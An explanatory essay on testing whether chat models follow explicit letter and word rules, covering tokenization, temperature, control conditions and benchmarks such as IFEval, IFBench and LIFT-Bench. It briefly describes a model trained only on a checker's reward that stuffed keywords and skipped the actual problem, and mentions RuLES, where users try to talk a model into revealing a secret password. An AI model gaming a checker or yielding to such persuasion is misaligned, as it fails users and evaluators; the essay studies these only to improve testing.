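# Whether chat models can follow explicit rules about words and letters, and how to test it

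## The question, and how a chat model reads and writes words

A chat model is a program that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. People often attach conditions to their requests, and some of these concern the words and letters of the answer, such as writing a sentence without the letter e, naming a word that ends in t, or using exactly fifty words. An explicit rule is a condition like these that the prompt states and an answer either meets or breaks. Explicit rules make good tests because anyone can check, letter by letter, whether an answer meets them.

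In September 2026, a video of ChatGPT's voice mode miscounting the e's in "seventeen" went viral. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes how a content creator who goes by Husk asked it how many there are. It answered three instead of four, spelled the word aloud correctly, and then answered three again. Husk objected repeatedly, but the answer never changed.

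The voice mode also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6, then OpenAI's newest model family. An OpenAI employee explained in a public reply that the answer had come from an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so in this case. Husk asked why a user's objection would not trigger the handover, and the employee agreed that this was a "good point".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that the voice model keeps the conversation going and delegates whatever needs web search or deeper reasoning. The voice model decides when to delegate. In OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, a guide for developers who build on the same model, the template tells it to request help when a question needs "careful reasoning" and to answer alone when the conversation already holds the answer. If ChatGPT's own instructions resemble the template, the voice model could easily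 answer a question about one short word alone when it should request help.

The episode raises the questions of whether chat models can apply an explicit rule about words and letters, and what one failure or success proves.

The clip is weak evidence on the first point, because GPT-6 never received the question. Even GPT-Live-1 did not answer consistently. It answered "two" when Husk asked it the same question on the model's release day in July, according to Dellinger (2026) in *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker*. Chance or a change to the model in between could explain the difference.

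A single success is also hard to interpret. The classic question is how many r's there are in "strawberry". Most models now get it right (GPT-Live-1 did not), but Dellinger points out that developers may have trained them on that question to avoid embarrassment. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) gives this suspicion some support, reporting that recent models still make mistakes on small variants of the strawberry prompt.

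Compliance is the observed fact that an answer meets the rule, whatever the cause. Rule-following is compliance that depends on the rule, so a different rule would have led to a different answer. The rival explanation is fluent guessing, in which the model produces text that is likely in context, and that text meets the rule about as often as likely text would by chance.

### Rules a program can check

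Many instructions are no use for telling whether an answer obeys them or only reads well. Two readers can disagree about whether an answer follows "Be polite", and a smooth answer may persuade them both. "Contains no e" is easier to test. A checker, meaning a program that decides whether an answer meets a rule, needs one line of code for it and gives the same result every time, however well the answer reads. The tester can also change the e in the rule to an a, leave the rest of the prompt alone, and see whether the answer changes.

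One test prompt together with its rules is an item. Here is an item that will serve as the running example:

"Give a seven-letter English word whose second letter is r, that contains no e and that ends in t."

"Product" passes and so does "transit". It is more instructive to look at words that nearly pass:

| Word | Seven letters | Second letter r | No e | Ends in t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| product | yes | yes | yes | yes |
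| transit | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| protest | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| bright | **no** | yes | yes | yes |
| bracing | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| instant | yes | **no** | yes | yes |

Each of the four failures breaks exactly one rule. A hurried reader might accept "protest", but a checker will reject it. Because the item has many right answers, the checker tests the model's word against the rules instead of comparing it with one stored solution, and a model gains less from having seen the item before. The checker can test everything by counting and comparing letters except "English word", which requires a word list.

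"Seventeen" is a slightly different task, since the model has to give a count rather than write text that obeys a rule. The two tasks are closely related, though, because a model that miscounts the e's in a word it has just spelled out is likely to have trouble confirming that its own sentence has none.

### Tokens

The running example is only mildly annoying for a person, but it is harder than it looks for a chat model because the model does not receive letters.

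Before the model processes any text, software cuts it into tokens, chunks that are often several letters long, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed list. The list usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries, according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). An algorithm compiles it based on how often strings of characters occur, so common words tend to get their own entry and rarer words are split into pieces. *The difference between tokens and words* (2025) gives the example of "trumpet", which is one token in mid-sentence, and "flugelhorn", which is four ("fl", "ug", "el" and "horn"). OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters per token for English text.

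Take "strawberry" again. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, receives it as three tokens:

str | aw | berry

The first chunk contains one r and the last contains two, but the model receives only three numbers, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the chunk contains any r's. The model looks up an embedding for each number, a long row of values learned in training that mostly reflect the contexts in which the token occurs. If the training text gives enough clues, the model can also learn a token's spelling, either in those values or in its later stages, but it can't read the letters directly from its input.

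A capital letter, a space in front or a neighbouring punctuation mark can change how a word splits into tokens, and the model has to learn the spelling of each version separately. Rabe and colleagues count eleven entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary that differ in such details.

Some of the trouble with letters certainly comes from this. Rabe and colleagues trained pairs of small models on identical data, and in one model of each pair they mixed the characters of each token into that token's embedding. In the largest pair they tested on spelling, the model with the added characters was clearly better at counting letters and at naming the letter in a given position. But neither model could reverse even one word, so access to the letters did not help with rearranging them.

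The "seventeen" clip is consistent with that account, because the voice mode got the spelling right but the count wrong. I would not rely on the clip too heavily.

OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* lists audio as well as text among the model's inputs and outputs, so an account based on text tokens may not fully apply to that model.

### Prediction, sampling and temperature

A chat model reads and writes in tokens. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on the conversation so far. Software turns the scores into probabilities, then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities. It adds the token to the text, and the process repeats.

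A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If token *i* has score $s_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}$$

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it more evenly. At temperature zero, by convention, the software picks the top-scoring token instead of drawing one at random.

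In the running example, suppose that "product", "protest" and "bright" are single tokens and the only candidates, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. The model then breaks a rule in four runs out of ten. At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and it breaks a rule in about two runs out of ten. At temperature zero, it always answers "product" and never breaks a rule. The underlying scores are the same in all three cases. Someone who runs the item once and sees "product" cannot tell which case they are in.

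The loop never compares the finished word with the rules. The phrase "contains no e" can affect the answer only by shifting the scores, which also depend on everything else that makes a word likely, such as how common it is. The loop also can't remove a token once it has been chosen, so if the model opens its answer with "pre", it has already broken the ban on e. If the whole word is one token, all four rules have to affect the scores in a single step, before the model has written any letter of the answer.

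### Instruction training, working text and tools

Instruction training is largely why the rules affect the scores at all. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. After this stage alone, the model may continue a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common in text. Developers then train it on requests paired with good answers, and on ratings of its own answers, which makes it respond to the request in the prompt. Only measurement can show how reliably this extends to rules about letters.

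Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which they write working text before the final answer. There, a model can propose "protest", write it out as p, r, o, t, e, s, t, and drop it on reaching the e. The letters are now separate items in the text, and every later token can depend on them. The model still cannot erase anything, but a bad candidate in the working text does no harm as long as it stays out of the answer.

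According to OpenAI's developer guide, its reasoning models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of working text that the user does not see. Developers choose how much effort the model uses, on a scale that can run from "none" to "max", though some models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, don't accept "none". The guide lists voice applications as a typical use for "none", because a spoken conversation leaves little time to reason.

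Working text counts against the output budget, the largest number of tokens a model may write. Even when the answer is one seven-letter word, as in the running example, the budget has to cover the search for that word. If the model reaches the limit while it is still reasoning, the response can end before any visible answer appears. In the running example, the reply would then be empty, and a careless checker would record it as a broken rule. OpenAI advises developers who are starting out to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and answer together.

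Finally, some chat models can use tools, which means they can call other software and read the result. A model that can run code can count the e's in "seventeen" exactly with a one-line program, without needing to know how the word is spelled inside its tokens. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), GPT-Live-1 cannot execute code. A tester has to switch the tools off to find out what a model can do with letters by itself, but should leave them as users have them to find out what users will get.

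## How to tell rule-following from fluent guessing

A model with its tools switched off might answer the running example with "product", which meets every rule. It could have reached that answer in several ways. It may have applied the rules, so that the e in "protest" and "present" counted against them. It may have recalled the answer from training text that contained this item or a close copy. Or it may have guessed fluently, giving a common word that it might have given even without the rule against e.

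One correct answer fits all of these explanations. They come apart when the tester changes the item, because they predict different effects:

| Change to the item | Applying the rule | Recall | Fluent guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rule out | Fewer answers comply | The remembered answer tends to come back | About as many answers comply |
| Change one clause of the rule | The answer changes to fit | The old answer comes back | Answers fit only by luck |
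| Reword the prompt | Answers still comply | Compliance falls once the prompt stops resembling the remembered one | Compliance drifts with whatever the new wording makes likely |
| Swap common material for rare | Compliance holds | Compliance falls | Compliance usually falls |
| Ask for a verdict on an answer | The model accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones | Verdicts are right only for familiar answers | Verdicts depend on how natural the answer looks |

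These predictions assume a model that either always follows rules or always guesses. A real model may apply a rule unreliably and produce likely text when it is uncertain, so the size of each change matters as much as its direction.

A control condition is a version of an item that differs in one respect, chosen so that two explanations of success predict different results. For the running example, a tester could proceed like this:

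1. Delete "contains no e", ask the question many times, and count the answers that happen to have no e.
2. Put "no o" in place of "no e" and leave every other word alone.
3. Keep the rules but reword the request: "I need an English word of seven letters. R comes second, t comes last, and e appears nowhere."
4. Change the second letter from r to d. The task is the same, but the right answers are now words like "adamant" and "adjunct", which are less common than "product".
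5. In a fresh conversation, show the model words such as "product" and "protest", along with its own earlier answers, and ask whether each one meets the rules.

### Leaving the rule out

A compliance rate means little until the tester knows how often answers would comply anyway. Suppose that 55 of 100 answers contain no e when the prompt doesn't mention e, and that 91 do when it bans the letter. If $p_0$ is the compliance rate without the rule and $p_1$ is the rate with it, then

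$$\frac{p_1 - p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

is the share of violations that stating the rule prevented. Here it is 0.36 / 0.45, or 0.8. A model that guesses fluently gets about zero on this measure, even though its raw compliance rate is 55%.

The chance that an answer satisfies a rule by accident depends heavily on the answer's length. Roughly one letter in eight in English text is an e. If letters fell independently, a sentence of forty letters would avoid e about once in 200 tries. An e-free sentence is therefore much better evidence of rule-following than an e-free word.

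Other rules are easy to satisfy by accident. Zhou and Shbita (2026) report in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* that a program that answered "AAA" to every prompt scored 17.55% on IFEval, a widely used benchmark of 541 prompts with rules that software can check. "AAA" obeys any upper limit on length, for instance. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored 19.72%. The baseline for measuring rule-following with IFEval is therefore about 18%, not zero.

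### Changing one clause

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the classic argument for this control in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has only ever added numbers below 57. Their record fits the operation "plus", but it fits "quus" equally well, an invented operation that gives the same result as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The sum 68 + 57 would show which one the person was using, because plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. Kripke also asked whether any fact about a person could settle what they meant, but a tester can leave that question aside. Any finite list of passed items fits more than one rule, and adding items of the same kind doesn't help, so the tester has to choose items on which the competing explanations give different answers.

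In the running example, replacing "no e" with "no o" does this for some words and not for others:

| Word | Under "no e" | Under "no o" |
|---|---|---|
| product | right | wrong |
| present | wrong | right |
| transit | right | right |
| protest | wrong | wrong |

A model that answers "product" to the first version and "present" to the second has changed its answer as the rules require, while one that answers "product" both times has not. "Transit" satisfies both versions, so a model could give it both times even if the clause had no effect on its answer. If most answers are "transit", compliance will be high on both versions, but the test will provide no evidence of rule-following.

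One way to tell rule-following from guessing is to vary a clause so that no single answer satisfies every version. If "ends in t" becomes "ends in g", "product" and "transit" both fail, and the model has to find a word like "bracing".

An early test used shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". A person who can undo one shift can undo any other in the same way. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave messages in all 25 shifts to GPT-4 and four other models of that period. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3% with any other shift. Those three shifts are the most common in web text. Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 seems to have learned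 a few particular ciphers rather than the general method. Anthropic's Claude 3 did better and could decode some of the rare shifts.

Reasoning mode closed much of this gap. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated part of the work with o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters, a much rarer task, with 99.9%. Scores that high can hide a difference between common and rare tasks, so the researchers made some tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was clearly better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

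The model also used far more tokens of working text for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was almost the same. When accuracy is too close to 100% to show a difference, testers can compare token counts instead.

Even loosening a rule can cause failures. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the word limits in 48 IFEval prompts from 50 to 800 in steps of ten. They found that raising the maximum from 600 to 610 words could make Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fail many items. Any text that meets the first limit also meets the second, so the new rule can't be harder to satisfy. The small edit evidently led the model to write a different text, and its control over length was too imprecise to keep that text within the limit.

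When a model fails after a change, extra controls can help narrow down why. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) did this well, though with an arithmetic puzzle and not a rule about words. The puzzle gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has, which is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters. Across four versions that differed only in the numbers, with 60 trials each, GPT-4's success rate ranged from near 0 on one version to near 1 on another.

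Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 failed because it misread the numbers or the family relations. They kept the opening of the puzzle and asked easier questions, such as how many siblings Alice has. Models answered these reliably whatever the numbers were, so problems with basic reading or simple addition did not explain the failures. Reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on the original puzzle, but their results still varied a lot between versions.

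In the same work, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, went from zero to strong results across the versions after the researchers trained it on puzzles of this type. Passing a changed item is therefore weaker evidence against recall if the developers trained the model on that type of rule.

### Rewording the prompt

Rewording a prompt keeps the rule and changes everything around it. Dong and colleagues report a drop of up to 61.8% in IFEval scores, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of rewording, though it is often cited that way. Zhou and Shbita, for instance, cite it as the effect of changes such as reordering instructions and rephrasing rules.

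Dong and colleagues wrote nine variants of each IFEval prompt. Three reworded it, three added a further instruction that was compatible with the original rules, and three changed the rule or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". They then counted how often a model passed the original and all nine variants. The 61.8% is the relative drop from the ordinary score to this all-ten score for the weakest open model in the study, Qwen3-0.6B. The table gives the percentage of groups in which a model passed every prompt:

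| Prompts that the model had to pass | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original only | 58.0 | 95.9 |
| Original and three rewordings | 41.4 | 90.4 |
| Original and three with an added instruction | 33.3 | 86.5 |
| Original and three with a changed rule or task | 34.2 | 88.7 |
| All ten | 22.2 | 78.4 |

Rewording alone did less damage than the other changes, and GPT-5 lost only 5.5 points to it.

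Even those losses overstate the effect, because a model is less likely to pass four prompts than one. If GPT-5 had a 95.9% chance of passing each prompt and its failures fell at random, it would pass all four in about 85% of groups and all ten in about 66%. Its actual rates were 90.4% and 78.4%. Its failures therefore clustered on certain items, and the drop could occur even if the variants were no harder than the originals.

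The models ran at temperature zero, though, where repeating a prompt should usually give the same answer. Changing the prompts did flip some results. To check whether rewording matters more than chance, a tester could run the original prompt ten times at the normal temperature, run ten rewordings once each, and compare the rates at which all ten runs succeed.

The rewording must also keep the rule the same. "Around 450 words" is a new rule, so a failure on it should be counted with the clause changes. Success under rewording rules out only recall that depends on the exact prompt. A fluent guesser can still answer "product" to either wording of the running example.

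### Swapping common material for rare

McCoy and colleagues also kept the cipher the same and varied the hidden message. Some messages were ordinary sentences from a news service, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For others, the researchers replaced some words with unlikely ones and then shuffled the sentence, which gave strings like "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the unlikely ones. When reversing a list of words, it was 97% accurate if the answer was a likely sentence and 53% accurate if it was not.

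A method that works letter by letter should not care whether the message makes sense. McCoy and colleagues explain why a model might, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output}) \times P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well a candidate answer matches the coded message, and the second measures how likely the candidate is as a piece of text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong answer, so the second makes no difference. But a model estimates the first factor imprecisely, so wrong answers keep some weight, and a more natural wrong answer can score higher than the correct one.

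One of GPT-4's errors illustrates this. The correct answer was that some people's names "were chanted for security reasons", but GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". Suppose GPT-4's reading of the cipher made "chanted" five times as likely as "changed", but the rest of the sentence made "changed" twenty times as likely as "chanted". Together, they would make "changed" four times as likely (20 ÷ 5). In tests built around such sentences, GPT-4 gave the more natural version more often than the correct one.

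Those results come from models that are now long out of date, and working text raised scores a great deal. But it did not remove the effect in the follow-up. On the ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. The model did well on rare versions of a task but much worse when the right answer was improbable text, so a test that changes only the rule would have missed this weakness.

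The swap can also give the opposite result. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested eight open models on English words and on random strings of letters with matching lengths. The tasks included counting the characters in a string, checking whether it contains a given letter, and recognising palindromes, which read the same in both directions. (A separate and much harder task, copying the text between two character positions in a long document, defeated every model. The best managed 6.75%.)

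In 172 of 197 comparisons, models showed no significant difference in performance between words and random strings like "qzvkt", even though they had seen the words before. In 23 of the other 25, they did significantly better on the random strings.

Larni and colleagues trace this to tokenization. Tokenizers split random strings into shorter tokens than English text, averaging 1.9 characters compared with 3.2, so less of the spelling is hidden from the model. The Spelling Bee study supports this explanation, finding that models counted letters better when they had more information about spelling.

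The evidence for the cause is weaker than for the effect. Larni and colleagues break accuracy down by number of tokens only for the character-counting task. On that task, without reasoning mode, accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for one-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. But words with more tokens also tend to be longer and rarer, and either could explain the decline. Accuracy was higher on random strings than on English words with the same number of tokens, but the strings were probably shorter. A cleaner comparison would match both the number of letters and the number of tokens.

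Unlikely text hurt GPT-4 in the cipher tests, but random strings helped the models in SyntaxBench. The results probably differ because GPT-4 had to write the unlikely text, whereas in most SyntaxBench tasks the models read the random string and answered with a number or with yes or no. McCoy and colleagues varied the probability of the input separately and found that it made little or no difference in most tasks.

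For rules about writing, then, the tester should make the answer rare. Changing r to d in the running example makes the answer rarer, but it also leaves fewer right answers, so the search is harder even for a model that applies the rules. Items with common answers and items with rare answers should therefore have similar numbers of solutions.

### Asking the model to judge answers

Models often have only one of two abilities, applying a rule when they write or judging whether someone else's answer meets it, even though a model that can do the first should also be able to do the second. Stating the rule correctly is a third, separate ability.

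Han, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Text Generation*, tested five chat assistants from 2024 on word ladders. In this puzzle, the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time, as in lead, load, goad, gold. Every step must be a dictionary word, no word may appear twice, and the ladder should be as short as possible. After the researchers explained the puzzle, each assistant described the rules in its own words and then attempted ten puzzles three times. The assistants systematically broke the rules, so a good restatement of rules is poor evidence that a model will follow them. Word ladders also require a search through the vocabulary, so the result doesn't show whether the assistants failed at the search or at following the rules.

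Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested separately whether models could define a concept and whether they could use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to write an example of it and 40% of those that asked them to edit one.

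Mancoridis and colleagues report that the models had a failure rate of 0.55 when classifying examples. They doubled the error rate on these yes-or-no questions so that 1 would mean chance performance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 28% of the answers wrong, compared with 50% for random guessing.

They also had models write an example or counterexample of a concept, then classify that text in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time on average. GPT-4o did so in 32% of cases, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, in fewer than 2%. The paper reports these rates doubled.

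Such contradictions help show where a failure occurred. If a model answers the running example with "protest" and later rejects the word because it contains an e, it could detect the violation but didn't use that ability while writing. If it accepts "protest", it may have the spelling wrong or may be interpreting the rule differently. A model can make the same mistake twice, so agreement between its answer and its later check doesn't show that it followed the rule.

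A model can also get many yes-or-no questions right by favouring one answer. On English words in SyntaxBench, the smallest model, Qwen3.5-2B, judged whether a word was a palindrome correctly about 70% of the time, but it leaned strongly towards "no". It recognised 43% of the palindromes and rejected 96.5% of the other words. Reasoning mode can strengthen such a lean. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B recognised 91% of palindromes without reasoning mode and 77% with it, while it rejected practically every non-palindrome either way. A tester should give the model equal numbers of right and wrong answers to judge and score the two groups separately.

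An obvious objection is that people also break rules they know. Someone who can explain exactly what a lipogram is may still let a forbidden letter slip into one, and nobody concludes that they don't know the rule.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people misunderstand concepts in a small number of consistent ways. A person who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake. They argue that such questions are valid tests for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. This is close to the problem of plus and quus, where quus is a rule that matches addition for small numbers but not for larger ones. A short exam works for people because few of them follow rules like quus, and nobody has shown that this is true of models.

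The argument is sound, but the comparison with people remains mostly untested. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that, in their judgment, no person who understood the concept would make, but they did not give the test to people. McCoy and colleagues are more cautious about their own results. They note that people also read likely sentences more easily and do better on practised tasks, and they say strong claims would require testing people under the same conditions.

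The reply shows that breaking a rule once doesn't prove that a model lacks the rule, just as a slip doesn't prove this of a person. But it doesn't justify inferring that a model will follow a rule because it can explain the rule correctly.

### Invented languages

Recall is hard to rule out with English words, because nobody outside the developer knows exactly what the training text contained. A tester can avoid this problem by inventing the material and the rules.

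*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) tests models on simple artificial languages drawn at random. A language's rule might be that each string must contain an even number of a's. In one task, the model was given a string of a's, b's and c's, with a 1 or a 0 after each letter to show whether the string up to that point belonged to the language. It had to predict the final 1 or 0.

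One study compared models, including GPT-5, with a crude program that finds earlier occurrences of the same few symbols and copies what came next. This is pure fluent guessing, and the models did worse than the program. However, the models had to work out the rule from examples, so the result is only weak evidence of how well they obey a rule stated in the prompt.

Petty, Hu and colleagues did state the rules in *RELIC*. They generated 200 artificial grammars, each a list of up to several hundred rules for building strings out of meaningless symbols. In a tiny grammar, a sentence might be an A followed by a B, where A is "t43 t51" and B is "t66 t72". The string "t43 t51 t66 t72" would then belong to the language, but "t51 t43 t66 t72" would not. The models received a grammar and a string and had to answer yes or no to whether the string belonged to the language, so chance accuracy was 50%.

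The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 70.4%. GPT-4.1 scored 53.9%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. These were the models of spring 2025, so the exact scores are surely out of date. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but their accuracy fell towards chance as either the grammars or the strings grew.

Petty and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the GPT-4.1 models' visible working text into two kinds. In some of it, the models tried to derive the string from the grammar or to show that no derivation existed. In the rest, they appealed to surface features such as the string's length. They mostly tried derivations for short strings and mostly guessed for long ones. A guess could still be right. In one case, a model correctly rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar.

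A model's working text doesn't always accurately show how it reached its answer, but the token counts support the same reading. A correct derivation takes more steps as the string grows, so a model that kept applying the rules would have to write more. The models wrote more up to a point and then wrote less. OpenAI hides o3's working text, but o3's token count rose and fell in the same way. Researchers can also look for signs of a rule in a model's internal activity.

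A model can therefore follow a rule on easy items and guess on hard ones, even when the rule and the prompt keep the same form. Running the controls at several levels of difficulty shows where the change happens, which a tester who uses only short strings or only long ones would miss. In RELIC, the models were using only about a tenth of their allowed tokens at the peak, so running out of output budget did not cause the change.

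## Choosing the rules and writing the items

Controls can separate rule-following from fluent guessing only if the test items suit those controls. The test's author has to choose the kind of rule, how much of the answer it covers, how hard it is, the topic of the answer, and how many rules to combine.

Three published tests differ in their rules and tasks. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which uses 25 types of rule, such as "write in more than 400 words". *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which uses 58 new types to test whether models can follow rules they haven't trained on. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) introduced LIFT-Bench, in which models draft whole documents and most rules apply to a single section.

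| | IFEval | IFBench | LIFT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 2023 | 2025 | October 2026 |
| Rule types | 25 | 58 | 9 |
| Items | 541 | 300 | 784 |
| Rules per item | 1 to 3 | 1 or 2 | up to 80 |
| Scope of a rule | whole answer | whole answer | mostly one section |
| Subject matter | poems, essays, blog posts | requests from ChatGPT users | topics from Wikipedia |
| Checked by | a program | a program | a program, or a second model for content |

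### Kinds of rule

| Kind | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Write a sentence without the letter e | Long answers rarely comply by accident | A model may fail because tokens hide the spelling |
| Words | Use the word "tournament" three times | The model doesn't need to know any spelling | Often too easy for strong models |
| Counts | Write exactly 50 words | The tester can change the number and nothing else | The item has to define a word |
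| Order | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet | Likely text almost never complies | A sensible answer may be nearly impossible |
| Layout | Answer in five bullet points | Users ask for this all the time | Models often write lists without being told to |

The choice of rules has a large effect on the score. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on items that combined up to twelve rules, drawn from 36 types. The models avoided a forbidden word about 90% of the time, but they hit an exact word count at most 15% of the time. The same models would score far higher on a test made up mostly of forbidden words than on one made up of word counts, so the tester should report each kind of rule separately.

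There is also a case for avoiding artificial rules altogether. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to rules like IFEval's limits on the number of words in capitals, which they say have little to do with real applications. Their test uses 21 requirements from business writing, such as keeping sentences to 25 words or fewer.

Rules like these are a better guide to how a model will do at work than an artificial rule like "no e". But they make it harder to tell rule-following from fluent guessing, because good business writing often has short sentences anyway, and a model can produce them without applying a rule. Some of the 21 rules, such as "avoid contradictions", also call for judgment that a simple program can't supply.

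### The whole answer or one part

A ban on the letter e can cover the whole answer or only part of it, such as the second sentence. Banning it throughout is easier to state and check, but banning it in one sentence provides a built-in control, because the tester can compare that sentence with its neighbours. If e is missing from the second sentence and common in the others, the model has probably applied the rule where it was supposed to.

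One LIFT-Bench item requests an article about the Ice Hockey World Championships with three sections, and only the history section must be in German. The checker finds that section by its heading and ignores the rest, so the prompt must also require the model to copy the headings exactly.

Goldstein and colleagues also wrote items without sections, in which every rule covers the whole document. Most of the leading models did much worse on these items, even though the items had far fewer rules. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 on items with sections and 0.71 on items without them. Kimi K3, an open model from China, averaged 0.95 with sections and 0.84 without. On items with ten rules or fewer, all but one of the models they compared still scored significantly lower when the rules covered the whole document.

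The layout of the prompts may also be part of the reason. The prompts with sections listed the rules as bullet points under each heading, while the others ran them together in prose, which may be harder to follow. To isolate the effect of scope, a tester would need to keep the layout the same.

A rule can also cover a whole conversation. RuLES, an early test that Norman Mu and colleagues released in 2023, gave models rules such as keeping a password secret. A user tried to talk the model into breaking the rules, and a program checked whether it did.

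### Difficulty

A rule that every model meets, or that every model breaks, can't show a difference between models or between an item and its control. Vasileva therefore tested each rule alone on three models and adjusted it until the models met it between 20% and 80% of the time. Vasileva dropped rules that stayed below 5% or above 95%.

One of the dropped rules required short and long words to alternate. Vasileva loosened it twice, but the models still never followed it. Short words such as "the" and "for" are so common in English that strict alternation is hardly possible.

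The tester can often adjust the difficulty by changing a letter or a number. Roughly one letter in a thousand is a q, so if letters fell independently, about 96% of forty-letter sentences would contain no q by chance, while only about 0.5% would contain no e. Obeying a ban on q is therefore nearly worthless as evidence that a model can follow the rule. Vasileva drew most forbidden letters from the fifth to the fifteenth most common in English, which avoids both extremes.

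A rule that is suitably hard today may be too easy in a year, so it helps to write each rule at several levels of difficulty from the start, including some that no current model can manage.

### Subject matter

A tester's choice of topic can accidentally make a rule easier or harder to follow. Writing a sentence without the letter e is easier when the topic is fish than when it is cheese, because the word "fish" has no e. If the tester pairs one rule with fish and another with cheese, a difference in scores may come from the topics rather than the rules. Each rule should therefore appear with the same set of topics.

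IFBench takes most of its prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and adds a rule to each. Some rules make no sense for their prompts, such as a rule about computer code added to a request for a summary, so people read every item and removed the mismatched ones.

Even when a rule and a task are sensibly paired, following the rule can make it harder to do the task well. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a one-sentence summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. The best summary will almost certainly break the rule, so a model that breaks it may be prioritizing a good summary even though it can apply the rule. An easy task, such as writing a sentence about fish, largely avoids the problem.

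The score still has to depend partly on how well the response does the task, or nonsense will pass. Pyatkin and colleagues trained a model using only a checker for reward, then gave it a problem about a flower shop's profits along with several rules, one of which required certain keywords. The model repeated the keywords and never attempted the problem.

LIFT-Bench guards against this by also scoring whether each section covers what it should. A second language model makes that judgment, and it is lenient. It accepted 45 of the 78 texts that people had rejected. For short items, a tester can get most of the benefit without a judge model by requiring at least eight words and the word "fish", both of which a program can check.

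### How many rules to combine

IFEval averages about 1.5 rules per item, according to Purpura and colleagues, whose own items have between 1 and 20. With one rule per item, it is clear what the model got wrong. A failure on an item with more than one rule is harder to interpret, because the rules can interfere with each other.

Combining rules makes a model less likely to pass by luck. If ordinary text meets each of three unrelated rules half the time, it meets all three only one time in eight. Users also tend to attach several conditions to a request, and models become less likely to meet all of them as the number grows. A reasonable plan is to test each rule alone first and then combine the same rules. When a model fails a combination, the tester can then see whether it could follow each rule alone.

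### Keeping rule types out of training

Developers can use the program that scores a test to train a model to pass it. They add rules to a large set of requests and have the model answer each one several times. The program rewards answers that comply, and the training makes similar answers more likely. The 25 rule types in IFEval have been public since 2023, and developers have trained on them or on close imitations. A high score may now mean either that a model has learned to follow rules in general or that it has learned only those 25 types.

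IFBench was designed to find out which. Small models were already scoring above 80% on IFEval, but leading models of 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

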